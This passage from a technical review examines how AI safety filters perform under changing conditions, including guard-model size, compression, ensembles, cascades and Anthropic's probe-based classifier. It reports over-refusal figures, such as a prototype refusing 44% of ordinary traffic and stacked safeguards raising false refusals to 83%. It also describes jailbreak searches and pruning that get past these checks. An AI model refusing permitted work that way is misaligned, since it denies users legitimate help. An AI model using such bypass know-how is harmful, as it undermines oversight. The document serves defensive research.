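*TRACE* offers better evidence that size helps. The benchmark contains prompts in English and Chinese, final responses, and reasoning traces, which are the text that some language models write while they work towards an answer. Developers trained most existing guard models on prompts and final responses, so reasoning traces are a new kind of text for many of them. The table gives F1 in percent for the smallest and largest version of each family (PolyGuard is a guard model and has no connection with the Poly-Guard benchmark):

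| Family | Prompts | Final responses | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B to 8B | 48.4 → 73.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 | 52.9 → 63.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B to 9B | 49.4 → 60.5 | 50.4 → 57.9 | 53.9 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B to 8B | 85.5 → 88.4 | 81.5 → 83.6 | 71.8 → 75.7 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B to 8B | 83.5 → 91.2 | 68.7 → 84.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B to 8B | 88.2 → 88.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 | 76.6 → 84.3 |

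The larger model did better in all 15 comparisons. In the last three families, the gain was also bigger on reasoning traces than on prompts. The contrast was clearest in YuFeng-XGuard, whose two sizes tied on prompts, while the larger one led by almost 8 points on reasoning traces. A developer who tested only on prompts would have missed this difference and chosen the smaller model.

The first two families have the opposite pattern, with bigger gains on prompts. Their small versions score around 50 everywhere, which for Llama Guard 3 is again about what random flagging would achieve. Because these small models already do poorly on the familiar task, their scores have little room to fall on an unfamiliar one.

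The benchmark also allows a rough comparison of training data. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard start from the same base models, but Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.80 million. On reasoning traces, YuFeng-XGuard leads by 4.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters and by 8.5 points at 8 billion. The small YuFeng-XGuard slightly outscores the large Qwen3Guard (76.6 against 75.7), so more or better data made up for a thirteenfold difference in size. *TRACE* treats this as only suggestive evidence that data quantity matters, because the two families also differ in data quality and training (YuFeng-XGuard, for instance, was trained to explain its verdicts).

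Two features of the benchmark may favour particular model families. Three language models voted on the safety labels, and one of them belongs to the Qwen series, which also supplied the base models for the three strongest families. The harmful prompts come from S-Eval, an earlier collection, several of whose creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. Both features could raise a whole family's scores, but they are less likely to create a gap between its small and large versions.

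Prompts in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64 produce a more severe shift. Qwen3Guard's F1 on these prompts rises with model size, from 2 to 25 to 44. A filter has to decode such a prompt, at least roughly, before it can judge the content, and larger language models are generally better at this. But on the reasoning traces that followed such prompts, Llama Guard 3's F1 falls from 45 at 1 billion parameters to 2 at 8 billion. The 45 may well be another result of guessing, since a filter that flags half of everything gets a much higher F1 than one that rarely flags anything.

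### Size after training on more formats

Another experiment suggests that the advantage of size can disappear once a guard model has been trained on enough formats. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite each one in other formats: a conversation of several turns, a log of an AI agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard further on the resulting 8,482 texts.

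Part of their training objective makes the model treat versions of the same case alike. For each text $i$, the model computes a vector $z_i$ of length 1. If text $p$ is another version of the same case with the same label, the added loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/t)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/t)}$$

where $a$ runs over the other texts in the batch and $t$ is a constant. The loss is low when $z_i$ lies close to $z_p$ and far from the vectors of other cases. A feature specific to one format, such as the layout of a tool log, pushes two versions of a case apart, so training discourages the model from using it. This is a form of regularisation, with a penalty aimed at one particular shift.

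Pham and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks. ATBench contains logs of agents in a format absent from the training data. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply written policies that the training data didn't include:

| Model | ATBench F1 | PolicyGuardBench F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
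| UniGuard, 4B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| UniGuard, 8B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B, without the added loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |

Before the extra training, the 4-billion-parameter model led the small one by 14 points on DynaBench. Afterwards, the three sizes were within about one point of each other on every benchmark. Without the added loss, the small model scored between 10 and 27 points lower. Without the single-agent logs, it scored about 4 points lower on each of the two agent benchmarks, which is still more than it could gain from being scaled up to 8 billion parameters. F1 hardly changed on ordinary prompts and responses, so training on the new formats didn't make the model worse at the old ones.

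There are two reasons for caution. A filter that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 on a test set that is half harmful. If ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are roughly balanced, scores of 65 to 67 are not impressive at any model size, and F1 could hide differences in how well the models rank the examples. Also, 1,000 cases may be too few for a large model to benefit from its size. In *TRACE*, larger models gained more from additional data than small ones did.

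### What a controlled test would hold fixed

Like the experiment proposed earlier for trigger words, a controlled test of size would train several sizes of one language model on the same data. It would also give them all the same policy, set every threshold to give the same FPR on the same harmless traffic, and measure recall both on fresh data from the training sources and on entirely new sources. In the notation of the first section, the effect of size on the shift gap is

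$$\big(E_{\text{use}}-E_{\text{same}}\big)_{\text{small}} - \big(E_{\text{use}}-E_{\text{same}}\big)_{\text{large}}.$$

YuFeng-XGuard loses 11.7 points of F1 when it moves from prompts to reasoning traces at 0.6 billion parameters, and 4.0 at 8 billion. If prompts stand in for familiar data and reasoning traces for new data, the larger model loses 7.7 points less when the data changes. This is only an approximation, because the two kinds of text also differ in length and difficulty, and nobody matched the thresholds.

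Each size would also need its own training settings. Kim and colleagues found that larger language models did worse on limited data until they increased the weight decay, so comparing guard models with one fixed setting could make the larger ones look worse than they are. Training each size with several random seeds would show whether a difference of one or two points is likely to be chance.

Comparisons between families meet few of these conditions, because the models differ in base model, training data, policy and threshold, and often in age. Even comparisons within a family usually don't control the threshold. Young's study didn't, and it found that the smaller Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models were more accurate on public prompts than the larger ones. Small models can clearly compete when their training suits the test. For example, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on altered policies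 matched an 8-billion-parameter guard, though a large model with the same training might have done better.

### A small encoder against a reasoning guard

Some recent guard models write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether the reasoning is worth its cost. The training data came from GuardReasoner, a family of such models, and consists of 127,465 examples with a label and a written chain of reasoning for each. Na trained the same base model twice, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict. The experiment also included LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that outputs labels directly:

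| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The scores are averaged over three seeds and three tasks: judging prompts, judging responses, and recognising refusals. With Llama as the base model, the reasoning made no measurable difference. Na gives less weight to the T5 result because that kind of model may, for unrelated reasons, have trouble generating a verdict after a long text. The published GuardReasoner models scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion, so tripling the size added only 0.45 points.

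LeanGuard's lead over both is also small, and its base model is newer. Na therefore claims only that a small encoder is enough on these benchmarks, and suggests that they may be too easy for reasoning to help. Several test sets also come from collections, such as WildGuard and BeaverTails, that developers commonly use to train guard models, so the experiment may measure performance on familiar data more than performance under distribution shift.

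Na found signs that the reasoning guard's verdict is set before its reasoning is generated. When Na regenerated the chain of reasoning for each input, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A linear probe trained on activations at the end of the chain also gave nearly the same verdict when applied near the beginning.

The estimate that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation comes from a formula, not from measured speeds. If the reasoning is $T$ tokens long, the formula puts the ratio of costs at about

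$$(T+1)\times\frac{1.24\text{ billion}}{0.395\text{ billion}}.$$

This estimate includes a full pass over the input for every token of reasoning. In practice, systems usually store their intermediate results and process only the newest token at each step. With an input of 200 tokens and 200 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning guard would then need about 6 times as much arithmetic, not 100 times or more. The user may still wait far longer, because the model has to produce the reasoning tokens one after another.

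Na also corrupted a share $\eta$ of the training labels at random and measured how fast F1 fell as $\eta$ grew. The encoder kept a strong F1 even with a large share of its labels corrupted. This is less surprising than it may sound. Suppose that the true probability of harm for an input $x$ is $p(x)$ and that each label flips with probability $\eta$. The probability of a harmful label is then

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,p(x),$$

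which is above one half exactly when $p(x)$ is, as long as $\eta$ is below one half. With enough data, the best rule stays the same. Human errors are rarely so evenly spread. If reviewers label most questions about computer security as harmful, a filter of any size will learn to flag them, and a test with random errors won't reveal the problem.

LeanGuard kept far more of its recall than the reasoning guard when the false positive rate had to be very low. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. For an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, this difference in recall may matter more than the half-point differences in F1.

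### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

A developer can also train a large filter and shrink it afterwards. Pruning deletes parts of the trained network, and it comes in three main forms:

- Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, often those closest to zero already. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs keeps its shape, so ordinary hardware may run it no faster.
- Unit pruning removes whole neurons or other components. Removing half of the outputs leaves a layer with 4,096 inputs and 2,048 outputs, which needs half the arithmetic.
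- Layer pruning removes entire layers.

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. A simple version replaces a weight $w$ with $s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$, where $s$ is the gap between allowed values. With $s = 0.02$, a weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06. With four bits per weight, only 16 values are possible, but a billion weights take 0.5 gigabytes instead of the 2 gigabytes needed at 16 bits.

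Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the scores of a large one. If the large model gives a prompt a score of 0.7, the small model is trained to output 0.7 too, even if the original label was 1. The small model learns which cases are borderline, which a yes-or-no label doesn't show. It can also inherit the large model's mistakes and shortcuts.

Meta combined several of these methods in 2024 to make Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a filter that runs on a phone. Fedorov and colleagues removed layers and hidden units from the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, stored the weights in 4 bits, and used the 8-billion-parameter version as the teacher for distillation. The file shrank to about 440 megabytes, roughly a seventh of its original size. On Meta's own English test, F1 was about 0.90 both before and after compression.

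This shows that compression can preserve performance on familiar data, but it is little evidence about performance on new data. The uncompressed model did very well on Meta's test but was close to guessing on Poly-Guard and *TRACE*. Some of that contrast may be due to how the evaluators ran the model, but two filters can evidently agree on one test without either generalising. The compressed file, at about 3.5 billion bits, is also far too large for the compression bound to give a useful guarantee.

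Llama Guard 4, which missed two thirds of the harmful texts in the comparison of 14 guards, is a 12-billion-parameter model pruned from the larger Llama 4 Scout. It's unclear whether pruning caused its low recall, because there is no unpruned Llama Guard 4 to compare it with.

### A classifier halfway up the model

A more drastic form of layer pruning keeps only the first layers of a language model and trains a tiny classifier on their output. The developer can discard the later layers because the model no longer has to write text. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) cut several models at every layer and fitted a ridge classifier, a linear probe with an L2 penalty, to the activations at each cut.

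The classifier built on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had 897 trained weights and an F1 of 0.95 at the best layer. Llama Guard 3, pruned in the same way, gave 0.96 at both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The middle layers generally did better than the last one, probably because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Sawtell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing 30% to 50% of a language model's layers preserved nearly all of its performance as a text encoder.

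The F1 of 0.95 may partly measure how well the classifier recognises which dataset an example came from, rather than whether it is harmful. All 2,500 harmful examples came from SALAD-Data, a collection of unsafe requests, and all 2,500 harmless ones came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Sawtell and colleagues split this mixture at random, so a classifier that recognised the source could score perfectly on the test set. Five training examples were enough to beat both versions of Llama Guard, and fifteen were enough to beat GPT-4o. Fifteen examples are probably too few to learn a content policy, but they might be enough to learn that one source contains blunt questions and the other contains everyday chat. The guard models and GPT-4o had no chance to learn this difference.

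The study's second task, detecting prompt injections, avoids the most obvious version of this problem because both classes came from a single dataset of system prompts and user prompts. On this task, the same small Qwen model reached an F1 of 0.98 and needed 55 examples to beat GPT-4o. The activations at a middle layer therefore probably contain a useful signal, although the test data again came from the same source as the training data.

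### What an average can hide

Research on image networks suggests that average accuracy is not enough to judge a pruned filter. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that heavily pruned networks could have nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals while doing much worse on a small subset of images, often unusual examples of their class. The pruned networks were also more sensitive to corrupted images, such as blurred ones, a simple kind of distribution shift.

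Pruning could make a filter much worse on rare kinds of prompts without anyone noticing. Suppose 1% of harmful prompts are in a language that was rare in the training data, and pruning reduces recall on them from 90% to 40% but doesn't affect recall on the rest. Overall recall would fall by only half a percentage point, which is less than the variation between random seeds in many studies. An attacker who discovered the weakness would switch to that language.

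Pruning has made some chat models better at refusing harmful requests and others worse. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) report in *Pruning for Protection* that moderate weight pruning made some chat models more resistant to jailbreaks without further training. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety. This largely disabled the model's refusals but left its other abilities mostly intact. The choice of weights to remove can therefore matter more than the number removed.

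These experiments tested whether a model refuses, not whether a separate filter detects harm, so we can't use them to predict how pruning would affect a guard model. None of the pruning results here compares the same safety filter before and after pruning on harmful and harmless prompts from new sources. A developer with an existing guard model could run that comparison without retraining it. They would prune the model by several different amounts, reset the threshold each time to keep the same false positive rate, and measure recall separately for each new source, language and type of attack.

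## When do several filters do better than one?

Several filters do better than one when they make different mistakes. Filters trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, in which case a second filter mostly adds computation. The gain also depends on how the developer combines the filters. The developer can average their scores and compare the average with a threshold, flag an item if any filter flags it, or run the filters as a cascade.

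### Averaging scores

Suppose a developer trains $n$ filters. Across repeated training runs, each filter's score on a given prompt has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two filters' scores have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the scores then has variance $n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2$, because there are $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

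Averaging the scores of five filters cuts the variance to a fifth of a single filter's if the scores are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, five filters cut it to 60%, and no number of filters can bring it below 50%. At a correlation of 0.9, five filters cut it only to 92%.

Averaging leaves the bias unchanged. If tidy punctuation predicts harm in the training data, five filters trained on that data will probably all learn to rely on punctuation, and their average will rely on it too. A chance association with the village of Milton can also remain after averaging, because all five filters train on the same three prompts that mention it. Only training the filters on different samples would weaken that association.

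Studies of harm detection report modest gains from combining classifiers. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of four language models and tried all 11 combinations of two or more, using a small network that learned to weight their scores. The best combination used three of the models and averaged an F1 of 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. The true gain may be slightly smaller, since this was the best of 11. Combinations of Qwen and Llama models tended to beat pairs from one family, as the formula predicts if models with different pretraining make less correlated errors.

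Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) built a system of nine voters to detect harmful posts in German (*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*). The voters differed in language model, training method and the classes they covered, so that their errors would be as independent as possible. The system came first in all four parts of the competition. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from independent errors and how much from strong individual voters.

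### Flagging if any filter flags

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the miss rates of two filters, and let $\rho$ now be the correlation between their errors, where an error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0. The probability that both miss a harmful item is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each filter misses 10%, both miss 1% when their errors are independent, and $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$ when the correlation is 0.5. The same formula gives the overlap between false alarms. For two filters that each miss 10% of harmful items and flag 1% of harmless ones:

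| Error correlation | Harmful items that both miss | Harmless items that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Combining two filters with independent errors therefore reduces misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. An operator with a fixed tolerance for false alarms has to raise both thresholds, which loses some of the gain in recall.

An invented example compares the rules at the same total FPR of 0.1%. Harmless items have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two filters' scores are independent. In one case, attacks have a mean score of 3 on both filters. In the other, each filter recognises only half of the attacks, so every attack has a mean of 5 on one filter and 0 on the other:

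| Rule | Recall, both filters recognise every attack | Recall, each recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 46% | 49% |
| Average of the scores | 88% | 67% |
| Flag if either filter flags | 62% | 96% |

If two filters both detect the same attacks, averaging their scores works better than flagging an input when either score crosses its threshold. Two fairly high scores together are strong evidence of an attack, even if neither crosses its own threshold. If the filters specialise in different attacks, with each detecting only half, flagging on either score works better because averaging mixes one filter's clear signal with the other's noise.

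Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used this rule, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on a sample of requests from people hired to attack it. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time with no classifier, 2% with the prompt classifier and 0.5% with both, so the response classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the prompt classifier missed. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and high recall is easy to achieve with a refusal rate that high.

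For a later pair of filters, aimed at chemical weapons, they chose the two thresholds together. They tried many combinations and, from those that kept the whole system's false alarms below set limits, picked the one with the highest recall. This pair raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

### Cascades

A cascade saves computation but can lose recall. If the second filter, which uses more compute, makes the final decision, the system catches an attack only when both filters do. Two filters with 90% recall then catch 81% of attacks if their errors are independent and 85.5% if the correlation is 0.5, so correlated errors help here. The developer has to set the first filter's threshold low enough that it rarely misses an attack. This is acceptable because a harmless item that it passes on gets another check instead of a refusal. Google DeepMind's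 cascade for Gemini also let the probe flag the clearest cases without the second filter.

If a light filter uses $c_1$ compute per exchange and passes a share $e$ of traffic to a heavier one that uses $c_2$, the average compute per exchange is $c_1 + e\,c_2$. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers at Anthropic, in which the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the first classifier's compute as 1, the average was $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$. The first classifier accounted for 77% of this, so replacing it with a filter that used almost no compute was the obvious way to save more.

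The final system uses a linear probe for the first stage and passes 5.5% of traffic to the second. The probe uses negligible compute, so total compute falls to about $0.055 \times 3 = 0.165$, an eighth of the earlier figure.

### How Anthropic trained its probe

The probe scores a response as the model writes it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several hundred harmless tokens, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those tokens low. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this.

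First, they smoothed the scores. At each token $t$, the probe computes a raw score $z_t$ from the activations of all the model's layers. Training uses the average of the latest 16 raw scores:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

As with the rolling-window probe, a single odd token then can't produce a high score. In use, the system keeps an exponential moving average instead, so it stores only one number between tokens.

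They also weighted the loss towards the places where the probe's smoothed score is highest:

$$\sum_t a_t\,\ell\big(\sigma(\bar z_t),\,y\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(\bar z_u)}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability. Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2 at three points, because the harm appears only at the end. With equal weights, the average loss is 2.72, and nearly all of it comes from the two low scores, even though they are correct for the text so far. The weighted loss is 0.15, because the last point gets over 99% of the weight. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the loss on the highest score, which is appropriate because one high score is enough to cut off a response.

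Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose earlier attempts were not in the training data. Each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. A probe on all the layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse, so more trained parameters helped, at least on new attempts at the same kind of task. The test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it can't show whether the probe would have trouble with very long prompts, as some of Google DeepMind's probes did.

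### The probe joined with a fine-tuned classifier

At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of the two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as few as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues then took a weighted average of the raw scores for each pair of filters. The probe and the larger classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone, while combining the two fine-tuned classifiers helped only modestly.

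Their explanation is that the probe's mistakes are more independent. On the same attacks, the scores of the probe and the larger classifier had a lower rank correlation (a measure of how similarly they order the exchanges) than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers, even though all three learned from the same kind of data. This makes sense because the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the classifiers read only the text.

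But the probe was also a better filter than the smaller classifier, so it would probably have been the better partner even with equally correlated scores. Pairing the Haiku classifier with a second one of equal strength would separate the effect of correlation from the effect of filter strength.

The weights are a smaller concern. Cunningham and colleagues chose them to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which makes the combined result look slightly too good. But equal weights did nearly as well, so little of the gain can come from this tuning. The production system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and uses the combined score only for exchanges that the probe has passed on to the classifier.

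They ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, and it would have flagged 0.05% of it, or one exchange in 2,000. The table compares it with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions, and the first row is Anthropic's own later version of the original pair:

| System | Guarded model | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Traffic flagged |
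|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in about 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and well supported, but the evidence for better protection is much weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade before it, attackers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the original pair, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final system therefore seems to give about the same protection as the earlier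 cascade, or better, with an eighth of the computation.

Other differences also make the comparison less clear. The systems guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the filter matters more than the model behind it. For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed half of the test questions, raised the rewards and gave attackers more examples.

Anthropic designed the systems, recruited the attackers and graded the results. Experts outside its paid programme also found attacks on the two-classifier cascade that the programme's participants had missed. These attacks worked across the test questions, though finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

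### When an attacker adapts to each filter

The formula for joint misses applies only when both filters judge the same prompts, as they do on a fixed test set such as the attacks Anthropic used to measure its rank correlations. It does not apply when an attacker searches for a prompt that gets past filter A and then, separately, for one that gets past filter B.

Suppose the attacker finds one wording of a harmful request that gets past A but not B, and another that gets past B but not A. A table with one row per request would record a miss for both filters, as if they shared a weakness. Yet a system that blocks anything either filter flags would block both wordings. The attacker might still find a third wording that gets past both filters, and the two separate searches can't show whether one exists.

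Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an August 2026 study, therefore keep three measurements apart:

- Correlation by request shows whether the same harmful requests get past both filters when the attacker targets each filter separately.
- Correlation by prompt shows whether both filters miss the same wording, and it is the correlation that the formula requires.
- The success rate against the combined system shows what an operator would actually face.

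One study added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to attack. Five were filters: a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two linear probes and two simple checks on the text. The other two change how the model responds. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other queries the model on altered copies of the prompt. An automated search attacked each safeguard separately on 100 harmful requests.

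Much of the correlation between safeguards arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Leaving out the guard model, the correlation by request for pairs of safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search repeatedly with no safeguard, the runs correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026, far less than the measurement uncertainty. After they adjusted for how easy each request was to get answered, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

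The correlation by prompt was misleading for a different reason. One text check and one probe blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, so their errors had a correlation of 1. This reflected only that neither filter blocked anything. Including the unprotected model in the comparison made this clear, because its errors also had a correlation of 1 with those of both filters.

When the search targeted whole combinations, none of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards other than the guard model together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six. Adding the guard model reduced this to 2.3%, but the guard model alone let through only 3.0%. The other six safeguards therefore added little or no protection to the guard model, and they raised the refusal rate for harmless requests chosen to resemble the harmful ones from 26% to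 83%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that combinations did worse than separate tests of their members would predict. For the six safeguards, the requests that got past every member when tested separately came to 47%, ten points below the measured 57%. For the pairs, the difference was 7 to 9 points. They attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search could explain most of it. With no safeguard, each run succeeded on 74% of requests. Given the correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only

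$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%.$$

Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear together to block 7 points more than they really do. An operator still shouldn't estimate a system's protection by combining separate attack results.

The false refusals are a clearer case of interaction, since no search is involved. When the members were tested one at a time, 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled set refused 83%. If every member only allowed or blocked a fixed prompt, the two figures would be equal, because the set would refuse exactly the requests that at least one member refuses. The extra refusals most likely come from the two safeguards that change the model's responses.

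Finally, the guard model's strength depended on the attack. One automated attack got past it 3% of the time, while another got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. Testing with the first attack alone would have suggested that an operator needs only the guard model. Both attacks used small open models and single messages, so the exact rates don't carry over to a system like Anthropic's, whose attackers targeted the whole combination from the start.

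### Would one larger network do as well?

The standard way to combine large neural networks is the deep ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data and average their predicted probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Bagging, an older method that trains each network on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement, made their results worse because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

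Averaging several training runs doesn't help with a linear probe that has an L2 penalty. The usual loss for such a probe has a single lowest point, so five runs that train to completion end up with the same weights, and their average is the same probe. Averaging can help only if the probes use different data, layers or language models.

For larger networks, ensembles improve performance on new kinds of data, but a single better network seems to improve it just as much. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared single image classifiers with ensembles of four. A single network's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on a shifted test set quite precisely, and the same relationship held for ensembles. An ensemble therefore had about the same shift gap as a single network with equal accuracy on familiar images, even when the ensemble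 mixed different architectures.

In one comparison, four copies of a standard network and one wider network had the same average squared error, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on shifted ones. They also improved on largely the same images, with their gains over one standard network having a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones.

Abe and colleagues also found that disagreement among an ensemble's members added little to one network's own confidence as a warning of unfamiliar data. The members disagreed more on shifted images, but the extra disagreement nearly vanished when the comparison included only images on which the individual networks were equally unsure.

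Forcing the members to disagree can make an ensemble worse. For squared error, the ensemble's error on an item splits exactly:

$$(\bar s - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2$$

The first term on the right is the members' average error, and the second is their disagreement. If the label is 1 and two members output 0.9 and 0.5, the average error is 0.13 and the disagreement is 0.04, so the ensemble's error is 0.09. More disagreement reduces the ensemble's error only if the average error rises by less than the disagreement does. When both members correctly output 0.99, pushing them apart mostly makes one of them wrong.

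In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles with varying rewards or penalties for disagreement among their members. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, which are already confident and correct on most items. In another set of over 1,000 ensembles, using stronger members helped much more than using more varied ones.

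The same probably holds for fine-tuned filters trained on the same data. Combining Anthropic's two fine-tuned classifiers gave only a modest gain. Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers from five sizes of one model series, with the same data and settings, and recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) rose consistently with size. For prompt classifiers, the larger models also had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. A developer who can run two such classifiers should therefore at least try one larger classifier instead.

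A probe joined with a text classifier differs from an ensemble of image networks, which all received the same pictures, because the probe has access to computations that the text classifier never receives. The probe also adds almost no compute, so the alternative that uses the same compute is a single classifier of the same size. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't compare the pair with a single larger classifier, or measure how the pair's advantage changes between familiar and new kinds of attack. We therefore can't tell whether the pair has a smaller shift gap or is just a better filter on both kinds of attack.

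Training the members on different datasets might reduce the shift gap more. Abe and colleagues (2023) note that extra training data is one of the few settings in which earlier work found a benefit from encouraging diversity. A punctuation shortcut in one dataset may be absent from another, so the second filter has a better chance of catching an attack that the first misses because of its shortcut. However, if contractors wrote the harmful prompts for both datasets in the same tidy style, both filters will probably learn the same shortcut, even if the datasets share no prompts.

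## How can a filter be measured once it is deployed and conditions change?

An operator can always count how many items a deployed filter flags, but needs labels to find out how many of those flags are wrong and how many harmful items the filter misses. Live traffic has no labels. If harmful items are rare, unlabelled scores are usually enough to keep the false positive rate (FPR) near its target. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to label traffic that the filter passed.

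### Why a threshold stops working

Suppose that a filter's scores on harmless test items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its scores on harmful items have the same spread and a mean of 4. A threshold of 3.09 then gives an FPR of 0.1%. Live traffic has a slightly different style, which moves every score by half a standard deviation:

| Change in all scores | FPR | Recall | AUC |
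|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.017% | 66% | 0.998 |
| none | 0.1% | 82% | 0.998 |
| +0.5 | 0.48% | 92% | 0.998 |

AUC doesn't change, because the ranking is the same in every row. The upward move raises false alarms from 1,000 to about 4,800 per million exchanges, which reviewers will soon notice. The downward move raises the share of harmful items the filter misses from 18% to 34%, but it can look like an improvement because false alarms fall to about 170.

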